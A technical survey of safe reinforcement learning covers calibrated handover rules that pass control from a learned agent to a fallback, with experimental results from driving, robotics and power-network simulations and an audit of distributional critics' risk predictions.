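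In one set of experiments, a learner chose records to add to its training data, and some records were forbidden. On three data sets, the method kept violations near a 20% limit while the learner's prediction error fell. In another set, a small language model proposed sequences of 32 tokens in a synthetic test modelled on biomolecular design. Without control, the share of infeasible sequences rose to over 80%. With limits above 60%, the controlled model slightly outperformed the uncontrolled one, probably because it wasted fewer trials. These limits are far looser than anyone would set for a physical catastrophe.

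The compromise policy also resembles a handover rule. One can sample from it by letting the new policy propose an action and accepting that action with probability $\min(1, \beta\,\pi_{\text{safe}}/\pi_{\text{new}})$. The test depends on how unusual the action would be for the safe policy and needs no critic. However, the guarantee concerns the loss from a single action in a given context. To cover a task in which actions affect later states, a designer would have to treat a whole trajectory as one action, and the ratios at each step would multiply. A ratio of 1.17 at each of 100 steps gives a total ratio of more than six million.

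### Certifying the switched system

A designer can instead choose the rule first and test the whole system afterwards. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2025) does this for a simulated car that overtakes one vehicle while another approaches. A simple hand-written controller drives and ignores the other vehicles, and the fallback is a policy trained by reinforcement learning, which reverses the usual roles. A learned value function predicts the smallest safety margin the fallback will achieve from a given state. A negative margin means a collision or leaving the road.

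They calibrated the switch on 10,000 states, each from a different run. From each state they ran the fallback for up to 200 steps and recorded how much the prediction had overstated the margin. $\hat q$ is the $1-\alpha$ quantile of these errors. The rule hands over control when the predicted margin for the next state is $\hat q$ or less. In terms of harm, the score is minus the predicted margin and the cutoff is $-\hat q$.

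The hand-written controller alone had violations in 46% of 50 trials. With $\alpha = 6\%$, five separately trained fallbacks reduced this to 8%, 22%, 2%, 4% and 6%. Lowering $\alpha$ should make the system more cautious, but violations did not fall steadily as $\alpha$ fell. Tabbara and colleagues suggest that this is because 50 trials are few and because a cautious switch activates the fallback far from the other vehicles, in states that were rare in its training. The fallback with the 22% rate also had the largest margin, 2.37, compared with 0.87 for the best one.

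The paper also tests a combined rule, which hands over only if all five calibrated predictions are negative and then follows the fallback with the highest prediction. When it could change fallbacks at every step, it had violations in 4% of trials. The best of the five alone had violations in 2%, a difference of one trial, and the paper describes the combined rule as matching it. Combining the five weakens the calibration, because one over-optimistic prediction is enough to prevent a handover. If each prediction is too optimistic 6% of the time and their errors are independent, at least one of the five is too optimistic 27% of the time.

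The first stage also calibrates for one state at a time, under an older version of the switch. A second stage therefore freezes the switched system, runs it from $N$ fresh starting states, and counts the number $k$ of runs with a violation. The probability that the next run is safe has a Beta distribution with parameters $N-k$ and $k+1$. If two of 50 runs had violations, a designer could be 95% confident that the true violation rate is below about 12%.

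An ordinary exact binomial test gives the same limit. The limit holds for any critic or fallback and covers the whole run, but the starting states must match those in deployment. Any change to the cutoff, agent or fallback requires a new test. If a designer tests ten cutoffs and then picks one, each needs a stricter test. Certifying a 1% limit with 95% confidence then takes 528 runs without a violation per cutoff, compared with 299 when testing only one cutoff.

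### Widening the margin after each update

Retesting after every policy change takes a lot of work, and a new policy's first runs happen before there are any test results. *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2025) carries a guarantee from one policy to the next by adding the largest effect the change could have. In its main example, a car plans around a pedestrian who reacts to it, and stays outside a zone of radius $r$ around the pedestrian's predicted path.

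In each round, the car follows its current plan many times and the method calibrates a radius $q$ that would have contained enough of the pedestrian's actual paths. A new plan might make the pedestrian behave differently, so the next radius $r'$ must satisfy

$$r' \ge q + \kappa\,|r' - r|,$$

where $\kappa$ limits how much the pedestrian's deviation can change per metre of change in the radius. When $q$ is smaller than $r$, the smallest solution is $(q + \kappa r)/(1+\kappa)$. With $r = 2$ metres, $q = 0.8$ and $\kappa = 0.5$, the next radius is 1.2 metres. Setting it to 0.8 at once would ignore the pedestrian's reaction to a car that now passes much closer.

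The method needs a safe initial radius, known limits on how strongly the car and pedestrian respond to changes, and a planner whose controls change smoothly with $r$. The formula requires $\kappa < 1$, and the proof that the radius converges requires $\kappa < 1/3$.

With a target of 90% and 1,000 runs per round, the radius shrank to about 0.78 metres while at least 90% of the pedestrian's paths stayed inside the zone. When the method recalibrated without the extra term, this share fell to nearly zero in the early rounds and recovered once the radius had settled. In a second test, with one drone flying among five others, the radius shrank from 8 metres to about 1 and the reward rose from about 1.6 to 2.68. Every method avoided all collisions in that test, so it doesn't show that the extra term was needed for safety. The test also used $\kappa = 0.6$, which is outside the range of the convergence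 proof.

The guarantee has a 5% chance of failing in each round, because the calibration data may be unrepresentative. If the rounds were independent, the chance of at least one failure in 20 rounds would be 64%.

The 2026 paper by Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues applies the same update to errors in a learned model of the system. In a simulated maze with 17 obstacles, the target was again 90%, here for the share of runs in which the model's error stayed within the margin. The share was 66.8% with a single calibration, 87.2% with plain recalibration and 99.8% with the wider margin. The wider margin was probably more cautious than necessary, since it far exceeded the target and all three methods avoided every obstacle. The theoretical constant behind $\kappa$ grows exponentially with the length of the task.

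A handover rule fits this approach poorly because the controls do not change smoothly with the cutoff. Near the cutoff, a tiny change can replace the agent's action with a completely different one from the fallback. A designer could blend the two actions there, but that creates actions that neither the agent nor the fallback would have chosen.

### A calibrated fallback for power networks

Zhang (2026) calibrates a handover rule in *Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation*. The agent sets generators, batteries and other equipment in a simulated power network. The fallback is an optimisation program that finds the cheapest settings for the current period within the network's modelled limits.

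The rule's score measures epistemic uncertainty rather than tail risk. Several networks each predict the distribution of future return, and the score is the average squared distance between these predictions and their average. Like other purely epistemic rules, this one leaves the agent in control when it faces a well-understood gamble such as action A. The system also estimates irreducible risk, as the average variance within the predictions, but the handover rule does not use it.

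Zhang sets the cutoff by comparing the agent with a reference policy on held-out states. A state is critical if the agent does worse than the reference by more than a set tolerance, either in reward or in the penalty for breaking the network's limits. The cutoff is the score that a chosen share of critical states fall below. Each trained agent needs its own cutoff because different ensembles produce scores on different scales.

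| Share of critical calibration states missed | Held-out episodes with a handover | Excess constraint cost removed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 75.8% | 94.0% |
| 20% | 61.5% | 88.0% |

The first column describes the calibration states. Zhang states no finite-sample guarantee for new states, and the rule uses the plain quantile without the $n+1$ correction. The calibration states come from artificial changes to daily demand, solar output and prices, while the study's wider set of unusual conditions includes sensor attacks and real data from other sources.

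The score detects unusual episodes better than it ranks harm, which helps explain the high handover rates. When an unusual episode was paired with a normal one, the unusual one scored higher 97% to 99% of the time. The score's rank correlation was only 0.46 with excess constraint cost and 0.61 with lost reward. Many unusual states are therefore harmless to the agent, and a cutoff low enough to catch the harmful ones also hands over control in many harmless ones.

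### Comparing costs with a safe reference

*SteinGate* (Chemingui, Fan and colleagues, 2026) applies a threshold to a batch of episodes instead of a single action. It compares the costs in an agent's recent episodes with a reference distribution that the designer considers acceptable. It divides each episode's total cost by the cost limit and caps the result at 1. The reference specifies how many episodes should have zero cost, how many may reach the limit, and how the rest should be distributed.

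The comparison adds up three kinds of mismatch: too many violations, too few episodes with zero cost, and a different shape in the distribution of costs between those extremes. If the reference allows 1% violations and has 60% zero-cost episodes, while a batch has 4% and 50%, the first two terms are 0.03 and 0.10. A kernelized Stein discrepancy measures the third using only the sampled costs and the slope of the reference's log density, so there is no need to fit a model to the agent's tail.

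The method multiplies the total mismatch by a weight $\lambda$ and adds it to the reference's own risk. If the result is within the limit, the next training update improves reward. Otherwise, the update reduces cost and ignores reward. The same agent keeps acting either way, so SteinGate changes the training objective without handing over control. A designer could use a similar test to decide when to withdraw a deployed agent, but it could not stop a particular dangerous action.

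Chemingui and colleagues prove that an update keeps risk within the limit with high probability if the policy changes little and $\lambda$ is large enough for that change. They tested the method on simulated robots with a cost limit of 25. In one navigation task, 98.7% of episodes late in training met the limit, and those episodes had an average return of 9.77. A method that fits an extreme-value model to the tail met the limit in 98.8% of episodes, with a return of 3.68, and a method that limits only the average cost met it in 25.8%, with a return of 19.21.

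Capping costs at the limit discards severity, so a cost of 26 counts the same as a cost of 2,500. Small batches also provide little information about rare events. The method still kept costs under control with eight cost samples per update, but a violation with a true probability of 1% would be absent from 92% of such batches.

### What an uninformative score costs

Calibration can set the miss rate of any score, even a random one. To catch 90% of dangerous cases with random scores, the rule has to fire on 90% of all cases. Suppose the scores of safe and dangerous cases both follow normal distributions with a standard deviation of 1, and the average dangerous score is higher by some gap. The table shows how often the rule then fires on safe cases.

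| Gap between the averages | False handovers at a 10% miss rate | False handovers at a 1% miss rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 90% | 99% |
| 1 | 61% | 91% |
| 2 | 24% | 63% |
| 3 | 4% | 25% |

Every entry in a column has the same miss-rate guarantee, so the guarantee doesn't show how much autonomy the agent keeps. Feldman and colleagues make the same point about their distance measure, since a better one reduces false alarms without changing the promised miss rate. Rescaling a critic's estimates cannot widen the gap, because it leaves their order unchanged, and attempts to recalibrate trained critics have sometimes failed outright.

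A designer can also calibrate on safe cases, which sets the false-handover rate but lets the miss rate vary. Some supervised systems set the cutoff from a budget of human time, which has a similar effect. With a gap of 1 and a 5% limit on false handovers, the rule would miss 74% of dangerous cases.

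## Simulation experiments: handing over to an automatic fallback

Even with a calibrated cutoff, researchers need an experiment to find out whether handovers triggered by a learned risk estimate are better timed than random ones. Simulators suit such experiments because crashes do no harm and researchers can replay the same episodes under different rules. The fallback in these tests is a program or a trained policy, so it responds at once, unlike a human.

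### Comparing rules at the same deferral rate

If the fallback is safer than the agent, almost any rule that hands over often enough will reduce accidents. A fair test therefore compares a tail-risk rule with rules that hand over equally often, either at random or based on a simple cue such as the distance to the nearest obstacle.

Suppose a tail-risk rule fires on 6% of all steps and on 90% of the dangerous ones. A random rule with the same deferral rate fires on 6% of the dangerous steps, so the risk estimate makes detection 15 times as likely. The advantage shrinks if a danger lasts several steps and one intervention is enough to end it. With a deferral rate of 20% and a danger that lasts ten steps, a random rule intervenes at least once in $1 - 0.8^{10}$, or 89%, of cases. The advantage is also small when handovers are very frequent. In one test, the power-network controller handed over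 in 61.5% of episodes, and a random choice of that many episodes would include most of the dangerous ones.

The length of each handover matters too. A fallback that acts for 20 steps in a row can complete a manoeuvre, but it may achieve nothing if those steps are scattered one at a time. A random rule should therefore match both the share of steps handed over and the typical length of a handover.

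### Violations after the handover

*Recovery RL*, from 2020, is an early example of the full arrangement of a safety critic, a cutoff and a learned recovery policy. The critic and recovery policy start from recorded examples of violations, which Thananjeyan and colleagues produced deliberately, for instance by steering a simulated robot into the nearest obstacle. For a block-lifting task they recorded 20,000 steps, of which 363 violated the constraint. They tried two kinds of recovery policy. One is a network that learns to choose actions with low estimated risk. The other learns a model of the environment, uses it to simulate sequences of actions, and picks the sequence with the lowest estimated risk.

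Four of the six simulated tasks involved steering past obstacles or through a maze, and one of these four used images alone as input. In the other two, a gripper had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours, and in one of these a second arm moved through the workspace. In the main physical test, a surgical robot had to use camera images to reach a target without touching 3D-printed obstacles.

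The main measure was the number of successes during training divided by the number of violations, with 1 added to each. On this measure, *Recovery RL* did 2 to 20 times better than the next best method in simulation and 3 times better on the physical robot. In the ordinary lifting task, the version of *Recovery RL* that plans with a model had both the most successes and the fewest violations. With the moving arm, *Recovery RL* succeeded less often than the best alternative.

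Most of the rival methods used the same pretrained critic, so the comparison gives some evidence about the value of a separate fallback. One rival rejected risky actions and resampled from the agent's own policy until an action passed. *Recovery RL* did better, which suggests that a policy trained for the task isn't a good source of safe alternatives.

In the lifting task, removing the pretraining on recorded violations made performance much worse. Freezing the critic and recovery policy after pretraining hurt performance far less. When the agent learned from the recovery policy's actions instead of its own proposals, it rarely completed the task.

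Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked which policy was in control when violations happened. The table gives the share of violations that occurred when the recovery policy was already in control.

| Task | Recovery network | Recovery by planning |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Maze | 83% | 86% |
| Maze from images | 72% | 58% |
| Lifting a block | 95% | 98% |
| Lifting a block near a moving arm | 55% | 27% |
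| Physical robot | 0% | not tested |

In most of these tasks, the rule had usually triggered a handover before the violation, so violations came more from a late switch or a weak fallback than from the critic failing to warn. The figures don't distinguish late switches from weak fallbacks, because Thananjeyan and colleagues count a late warning as a failure of the recovery policy. On the physical robot, the critic was the main problem, and most violations happened without any handover.

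The discount and cutoff settings make late switching plausible. If a violation is certain $n$ steps ahead, a perfect critic outputs $\gamma_{\text{risk}}^n$, and the rule fires only if this exceeds the cutoff. The maze used a discount of 0.5 and a cutoff of 0.15, so the rule could not fire until two steps before a certain violation. In the lifting task with planning, a discount of 0.85 and a cutoff of 0.35 allowed it to fire six steps before. A discount closer to 1 gives earlier warnings, but when Thananjeyan and colleagues raised it too far, the critic estimated high risk over so much of the space that it could hardly distinguish safe states from unsafe ones.

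They suggest that the critic could call a human supervisor in tasks where a recovery policy is hard to learn. The high percentages in the table support this only if the warning comes early enough for a person to act.

They did not compare the critic with random handovers or a simple cue. Distance to the nearest wall is an obvious cue to test in the navigation tasks, where a violation means hitting something. Without these comparisons, the results support the system as a whole but don't show how much the risk estimate contributes.

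Later tests were less favourable to *Recovery RL*. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Hierarchical Adaptive Chance-Constraint Safeguards* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2023) used it as a baseline on four simulated robot tasks. In one, a robot arm had to reach a button without hitting a cylinder that stood for a person. The average cost rate was 0.44 with *Recovery RL* and 0.46 for an agent trained without safety constraints. For a four-legged robot with a speed limit, the rates were 0.26 and 0.48. Chen and colleagues used each method's recommended settings, and a look-ahead of a few steps that suits one task may be too short for another.

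Their own method, Adaptive Chance-constrained Safeguards (ACS), adjusts the agent's proposed action until the estimated risk is acceptable, rather than handing over to a separate fallback. One of their tests measures recovery separately from the trigger. ACS and a policy trained to cause harm alternated every 100 steps for 1,000 steps on the button task. ACS quickly brought the cost back to zero after each hostile turn, while another correction method had not fully recovered when the next hostile turn began. Because the switching times were fixed, a late trigger could not explain the difference. Running the same test on *Recovery RL*'s two recovery policies would help to explain the percentages in the table.

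### The price of a tighter limit

*Ensemble Quantile Networks* (2021) measures the trade-off between safety and delay. A simulated 12-metre truck approaches an intersection with a blocked view and must yield to crossing cars. Every second, the agent chooses to stop, keep its speed or go. Its reward is 10 for crossing and -10 for a collision or a near miss. Hoel and colleagues made the other cars ignore the truck so that differences between policies would be easier to see.

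When the variance of the predicted return is too high, the fallback stops the truck before the intersection if it still can. Otherwise, it follows the agent's choice, so the handover changes nothing.

Hoel and colleagues trained five agents and tested each on the same 1,000 episodes in dense traffic. The first three columns of the table give their averages for agents with a single quantile network. The last column shows the added crossing time divided by the drop in the collision rate, both relative to the row above.

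| Permitted standard deviation | Collisions | Crossing time | Added delay per collision avoided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unlimited | 1.7% | 33.0 s | |
| 4 | 0.9% | 33.5 s | 1 minute |
| 3 | 0.5% | 34.7 s | 5 minutes |
| 2 | 0.2% | 39.2 s | 25 minutes |
| 1 | 0.0% | 61.2 s | 3 hours |

The last handovers add more delay per collision avoided than the first. The strictest limit still passes the break-even test if a collision is worse than three hours of delay, as any serious crash would be. On a real road, the delay per collision avoided would probably be longer, because other drivers brake for trucks and prevent some collisions themselves. The last row is also uncertain, because an agent with no collisions in 1,000 episodes could still have a true collision rate of up to about 0.3%, at 95% confidence.

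In one of their examples, an agent driving a truck sees a car slow down behind another car that is turning off. The agent takes this as a sign that the slowing car will turn too, and proposes to go. The predicted return has a variance of 12, about what a 3% chance of losing 10 instead of gaining 10 would produce. That is a standard deviation of about 3.5, so a limit of 3 stops the truck and a limit of 4 lets it go.

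Variance also increases with harmless uncertainty. With the discount factor of 0.95 per second, crossing in 5 seconds is worth 7.7 and crossing in 15 seconds is worth 4.6. If both are equally likely, the standard deviation is about 1.6, so the action exceeds a limit of 1 even when a collision is impossible. Handovers of this kind may account for some of the increase from 39.2 to 61.2 seconds, and a critic that predicted only collisions would not cause them.

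Agents can also avoid risk without handing over, by choosing actions according to the CVaR of the return. When Hoel and colleagues trained agents this way with a tail level of 10%, the collision rate was 0.2% and crossing took 45.0 seconds. The variance rule reached the same collision rate at 39.2 seconds. At a tail level of 50%, the collision rate was 0.6% and crossing took 37.0 seconds, compared with 0.5% and 34.7 seconds for the variance rule with a limit of 3. A designer can also change the variance limit after training, whereas each tail level needs a newly trained agent. This compares a handover rule with a training method, so it doesn't show that variance is a better trigger than CVaR.

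Adding a test for epistemic uncertainty prevented the last collisions with much less delay than tightening the limit on the spread of returns. With an ensemble of ten networks and that limit set at 1.5, the truck had a collision rate of 0.3% and took 47.2 seconds. Tightening the limit to 1 lowered the collision rate to 0.0% but raised the time to 71.1 seconds. Keeping it at 1.5 and adding a limit of 1 on disagreement between the networks also lowered the rate to 0.0%, with a time of 48.9 seconds. Hoel and colleagues attribute the improvement to situations that the agents had seldom met in training.

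They also tested an agent with an ensemble on cars travelling at up to 25 metres per second, compared with up to 15 in training. Collisions rose sharply when there was no limit on disagreement within the ensemble. A strict limit kept collisions close to zero, but more episodes ran out of time before the truck had crossed.

None of these tests includes random stops or a simple cue for comparison, and slower driving alone may explain part of the benefit. In a version with sparse traffic, agents trained on CVaR at a tail level of 50% learned to pass the blind area slowly. They had a collision rate of 0.1% and a crossing time of 24.0 seconds, compared with 10.8% and 15.8 seconds for agents trained on the average return. A fixed instruction to slow down near blind corners might do nearly as well without any learned distribution. The table therefore measures the drawbacks of handovers, but it can't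 show that return variance is a good way to decide when to hand over.

A tighter limit does not always reduce performance. ACS accepts an action if

$$A_C(s,a) \le F\big(k - V_C(s)\big),$$

where $V_C(s)$ is the estimated violation probability in the current state, $A_C(s,a)$ is the amount by which the action changes it, and $k$ is the tolerance. $F$ is a concave function that never exceeds its input. With $F(q) = q$, the condition becomes $V_C + A_C \le k$, which is an ordinary cutoff on the action's risk. With $F(q) = \min(q, 0.05)$, no action may add more than 0.05 to the risk, however safe the current state is. In either case, if the risk already exceeds $k$, the next action has to reduce it.

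Chen and colleagues varied the tolerance on the button task, where returns closer to zero are better.

| Tolerance | Return | Cost rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 (no correction) | −221.9 | 0.05 |
| 0.6 | −178.4 | 0.02 |
| 0.2 | −138.4 | 0.0032 |
| 0.05 | −196.3 | 0.0028 |

Moderate correction improved both safety and performance, presumably because hitting the cylinder also keeps the arm from reaching the button. Going from 0.2 to 0.05 reduced return considerably, while the cost rate changed by far less than its reported spread.

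On physical robots, ACS had fewer collisions than the unconstrained agent but also succeeded less often. In 50 attempts at picking fruit near a moving obstacle, ACS succeeded in 62% and averaged 0.24 collisions, while the unconstrained agent succeeded in 86% and averaged 3.6. In a second task, where a humanoid robot stretched out its arm, ACS succeeded in 50% of attempts and averaged 0.28 collisions, compared with 64% and 1.0 for the unconstrained agent.

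The row with no correction is a useful control because it keeps the underlying policy and removes only the adjustments. Chen and colleagues did not test random adjustments made equally often, or adjustments triggered by distance to the obstacle. Their sweep therefore shows that the adjustments help, but not how much of the benefit depends on the learned estimate.

### Agents that learn when to give up control

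As in SAILR, training with a penalty for interventions can lower the deferral rate. Kamran, Engelgeh and colleagues (2021), in *Minimizing Safety Interference for Safe and Comfortable Automated Driving*, tested this with a simulated car at intersections with hidden traffic. Their override uses a physical check instead of a learned risk estimate. The check assumes the worst plausible case, such as a hidden car arriving at top speed or the car ahead braking to a halt, and passes an action if the controlled car could still stop short of the conflict zone or clear it in time.

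The agent earns 1 for crossing the intersection and loses 1 if it proposes an action that fails the check, which also ends the training episode. Kamran and colleagues compared a distributional agent that maximises the CVaR of its return with an ordinary agent trained on the same rewards and a hand-written driving policy that always takes the fastest action that passes the check. The table shows two of their three test conditions. Interference is the sum of the squared emergency jerks per episode, where jerk is the rate at which acceleration changes.

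| Driver | Time, accurate sensors | Interference, accurate sensors | Time, noisy sensors | Interference, noisy sensors |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hand-written | 7.7 s | 83.6 | 7.8 s | 92.3 |
| Distributional, fastest tail level | 9.8 s | 25.0 | 8.8 s | 43.1 |
| Distributional, smoothest tail level | 11.7 s | 10.0 | 11.1 s | 25.5 |
| Ordinary agent | 20.0 s | 10.8 | 21.4 s | 14.2 |

Kamran and colleagues' main result is that the distributional agent caused 83% less interference than the hand-written driver and crossed 8 seconds faster on average than the ordinary agent. The interference measure squares the jerk instead of counting deferrals, so one emergency manoeuvre at 5 m/s³ counts as much as eleven at 1.5 m/s³. They also tried ten tail levels for the distributional agent and reported the best one for each measure, which somewhat overstates its performance.

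The same check kept every driver from colliding, so the experiment can't show that a learned tail prevents crashes. Kamran and colleagues did not test a random override, which would be a poor comparison because it would discard the check that keeps the car safe. The ordinary agent is a better comparison because it trained under the same check and penalty. It also needed few emergency manoeuvres, but largely because it waited, as its crossing times show.

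An agent can also learn to request the handover. In *Learning to Be Cautious*, Mohammedalamen, Morrill and colleagues (2021) made asking for help one of the agent's actions. The agent sees a handwritten digit and receives a reward of 1 for naming it correctly, 0 for a wrong answer and 0.25 for asking. If it knew its chances, it should ask whenever its best guess was less than 25% likely to be right, so the reward for asking sets the cutoff.

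Their method trains 2,000 networks to predict the rewards. In each round it draws $N$ of them, finds the $k$ under which the current policy scores worst, and improves the policy against those. As $N$ grows, this approximates optimising CVaR at a tail level of $k/N$. The tail covers epistemic uncertainty about the reward function, not chance events in the environment.

With one of 20 networks kept, the agent asked for help on 2% of familiar digits, 89% of pictures of clothing and 68% of letters. The letters it tried to name tended to resemble digits, such as "o" and "s". An agent that relied on a single network asked for help roughly 46 times less often on clothing and 69 times less often on letters.

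Those figures come from optimising the policy separately for each image. When the method optimised one policy for all the clothing images, the agent asked for help on only 29% of them. The networks that are worst on average over the set are often not the worst for a particular image.

The cautious versions' extra tendency to ask was stronger with 10% of the digit images than with all of them. Surprisingly, it disappeared with 1% of the images and some noise in the rewards. The networks had not seen enough examples to learn that asking always brings a small reward, so asking looked uncertain too. An agent may therefore fail to ask when it knows least, unless the designer tells it in advance that the fallback is reliable.

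Mohammedalamen and colleagues did not include a rule that asks for help at random, but the results on familiar digits partly make up for this. A random rule that asks on 2% of digits would also ask on 2% of clothing pictures, so asking on 89% of them is far better than chance. A rule based on a simple cue would be a stronger comparison, because clothing looks so unlike handwriting that the total brightness of an image might identify much of it.

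### A cutoff that follows the remaining budget

A fixed cutoff takes no account of the harm that has already occurred in an episode. Tomashevskiy (2026), in *From Cumulative Constraints to Adaptive Runtime Safety Control for Nonstationary Reinforcement Learning*, addresses this with a cutoff that changes at every step:

$$k_t = \frac{B - C_t}{T - t}\; g_t.$$

Here $B$ is the harm budget for an episode of $T$ steps, $C_t$ is the harm so far, and $g_t$ is a factor between 0 and 1 that falls when traffic is dense or changing quickly. With a budget of 10, an episode of 100 steps and $g_t = 1$, the cutoff starts at 0.1. By the halfway point, it is 0.02 if the agent has used 9 of its budget, or 0.18 if it has used only 1.

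No step can use more than an equal share of the remaining budget, so the total can't exceed the budget as long as the harm estimates are correct and some fallback action always stays within the cutoff. Unused budget accumulates, so an agent that has caused no harm before the last step could use the entire 10 on one action. That may be acceptable for wear on a machine but not for a collision.

Tomashevskiy compares this cutoff with a score that measures closeness to other vehicles or to the edge of the road and does not predict tail risk. *Recovery RL* and ACS use a learned violation probability, and Hoel and colleagues use variance. None of these methods hands over control when a learned CVaR of cost-to-go exceeds a cutoff, so their results are only indirect evidence about such a rule.

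Across four simulated driving tasks, each with four levels of changing traffic, the average collision rate fell from 8.2% without the rule to 0.7% with it. The benefit varied a lot. For merging, the rate fell from 10.0% to 0.05% in stable traffic, but only from 2.5% to 2.0% in the most changeable traffic. Without the rule, the agent collided less often in the most changeable traffic than in stable traffic, so more change did not always make the task harder.

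In most conditions, the cars also came closer to other vehicles or the road edge with the rule than without it. Tomashevskiy takes this as a sign that the rule intervenes selectively and does not simply keep everything far apart. The paper doesn't report an intervention rate, which would test this directly. It proves that the lost reward is at most $\eta\Delta_r/(1-\gamma)$, where $\eta$ is the highest chance of an intervention at any step and $\Delta_r$ is the largest loss of reward from one intervention. Without a value for $\eta$, this limit can't be calculated.

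The only comparison is with the same agent without the rule. This shows that some intervention helps in these simulations. Showing that the cutoff should adapt would require a comparison with a fixed cutoff on the same closeness score, set to intervene equally often. Comparing against a rule that intervenes at random, at the same rate, would show whether the score itself matters.

### When random handovers do well

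*Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) presents YRC-Bench, a set of tests for deciding when an agent should yield control to an expert and when it should take it back. The 19 test environments are three grid worlds, 11 video games and five robot-arm tasks. The agent has mastered an easier or different version of each task. The expert is a policy trained on the test version or, for the robot arm, a hand-written program. At each step, a switching rule decides which of them acts. The benchmark includes random handovers.

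Each step the expert takes incurs a penalty equal to a fraction $f$ of the expert's average reward per step. At $f = 1$, leaving every step to the expert gives a return of about zero. Danesh and colleagues measure the return at six values of $f$ and score each rule by the area under the resulting curve, so a rule has to do well over a range of penalties.

The designer has to choose the rule without access to the expert or the test tasks. Danesh and colleagues therefore train a weakened copy of the agent, use the full agent as its expert, and run the pair on the familiar tasks. They then use the cutoff that works best there in the real test. Choosing the cutoff from a perfect forecast of test performance instead made little difference in most environments, so this may be a practical method when expert time is scarce.

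The rules called the expert when the agent had low confidence in its choice of action or when a detector flagged unfamiliar inputs. Danesh and colleagues compared these rules with one that calls the expert at random, with a probability chosen in rehearsal. The random rule outperformed more sophisticated ones in several environments, and no method was best in more than three of the 19.

Danesh and colleagues showed that better moments for a handover existed by using reinforcement learning to train a switching rule directly on the test tasks with the expert present. The trained rule did substantially better in 10 of the 19 environments. Such rules usually worked better when their inputs included observations of the environment than when they had only the agent's internal signals. An agent trained to act alone may not represent when it needs help in a form that a rule can easily use.

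Random handovers may have done so well partly because an agent stuck in a corner of a maze stays stuck, so an expert action at almost any moment may free it. The coarse choice of cutoffs may also have put the confidence rules at a disadvantage. Danesh and colleagues took the cutoffs from every tenth percentile of the scores in trial runs, so a rule could fire on 0%, 10%, 20% and so on of the steps in those runs. A rule for rare disasters would need a rate between 0% and 10%.

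The rules also deferred at different rates. Danesh and colleagues tuned the random rule for the best score without matching its deferral rate to each rival's. If the random rule called the expert on half the steps and a confidence rule on a tenth, the random rule could win because the extra help added more reward than the penalty for calling the expert removed, even if the confidence rule's calls were better timed. The result therefore doesn't show that confidence scores would do no better than chance if the rates were equal. It also concerns average reward, not rare catastrophes, and a random rule would do badly against a danger that lasts a single step.

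A matched comparison would be practical in a simulator. Distinguishing a collision rate of 0.5% from one of 1%, with 80% power at the 5% significance level, takes about 4,700 episodes per rule. The random rule can copy the measured deferral rate and handover lengths directly. A rule based on distance takes more work, because the experimenter has to adjust the cutoff and rerun the system until the rates match. The experimenter could instead give every rule the same handover budget from the start. Similarly, ThriftyDAgger, a method for robots with human supervisors, sets its cutoffs from a target intervention rate.

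## Measurements: learned tails checked against true outcomes

The simulations in the previous section measured whether handovers reduced harm, but not whether the learned risk estimates behind them were correct. In a simulator, a researcher can check the estimates by returning to a state many times, taking the same action and recording what happens. Prasad (2026) did this for 33 trained agents in *Auditing the Risk Claims of Distributional Reinforcement Learning*, first posted in July 2026.

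### Restarting from saved states

The agents played Breakout, Seaquest and Asterix in MinAtar, a set of miniature Atari games. Fifteen agents used QR-DQN critics with 51 quantiles, nine used C51 and nine used implicit quantile networks (IQN). The randomness in these games comes from spawns and "sticky" actions, where the game sometimes repeats the previous action instead of the new one.

For each agent, Prasad collected 2,000 different states from play and saved copies of the simulator at up to 16 visits to each. The audit covered 49 states per agent. In each state, Prasad ran 2,000 rollouts for each of the two actions with the best predicted means. A rollout restarts the game from a saved copy, forces the chosen action and then lets the trained agent play until the game ends or for 1,000 steps. The 2,000 totals for each action approximate the true distribution that the critic is supposed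 to predict.

Two earlier versions of the audit gave wrong answers. In the first, copying the simulator also copied the state of its random number generator, so all rollouts of an action were identical. Prasad concluded that every predicted risk was false, then noticed that the outcomes were too predictable for a game with random spawns. The final version gives each restarted copy a new random seed.

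The second version used only 200 rollouts per action and counted any difference above a fixed threshold of 0.05 as real. In one high-variance Breakout state, however, two samples from the same distribution differed by about 0.07 on average. That version counted two-thirds of the predicted differences as confirmed, but all of those confirmations were due to noise.

### Measuring a predicted trade-off

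The audit concerns trade-offs between two actions, where one action's good outcomes are better than the other's but its bad outcomes are worse. Prasad measures the size of these trade-offs with the excess Wasserstein gap. With each action's outcomes ordered from best to worst, the gap is the average distance between outcomes of the same rank, minus the difference between the two actions' means. It is zero if one action is at least as good as the other at every rank.

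The table applies this to the actions A and B from the first section.

| Pair of actions | Average distance | Difference in means | Excess gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A (100 with probability 0.02, otherwise 0) and B (always 2) | 3.92 | 0 | 3.92 |
| B and an action that always costs 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| A and the same gamble with a disaster of 1,000 | 18 | 18 | 0 |

A beats B by 2 at 98% of levels and loses by 98 at the other 2%, which gives the gap of 3.92. The gap in the last row is zero, even though one disaster is ten times as bad, because the larger disaster is not preferable at any level. The measure identifies states where a risk-sensitive agent might choose differently from one that compares averages.

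Prasad ranked each agent's 2,000 states by the gap its critic predicted. Fourteen of the 49 audited states came from the top 2%, where the predicted trade-offs were largest, and the other 35 from lower down.

Prasad then used two tests to compare each prediction with the rollouts. The first confirms a trade-off if the measured gap between the two actions is larger than chance would explain. To estimate the gap due to chance, Prasad split the rollouts of a single action into random halves and measured the gap between them. For the second test, Prasad repeatedly resampled the rollouts and recomputed the gap between the two actions. A prediction fails if it exceeds 97.5% of the recomputed values. Sampling noise inflates these values, which makes the critic's predictions less likely to fail. Both tests correct for the number of states tested.

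### What the audit found

The table shows the share of predictions refuted in the top 2% of each ranking.

| Critic | Breakout | Seaquest | Asterix |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| QR-DQN | 84% | 84% | 66% |
| C51 | 81% | 95% | 57% |
| IQN | 64% | 79% | 40% |

Prasad refuted only 5% to 20% of the lower-ranked cases. The tests did not confirm a trade-off in any of the 1,617 audited states, and the correlation between predicted and measured gaps was close to zero for every critic and game.

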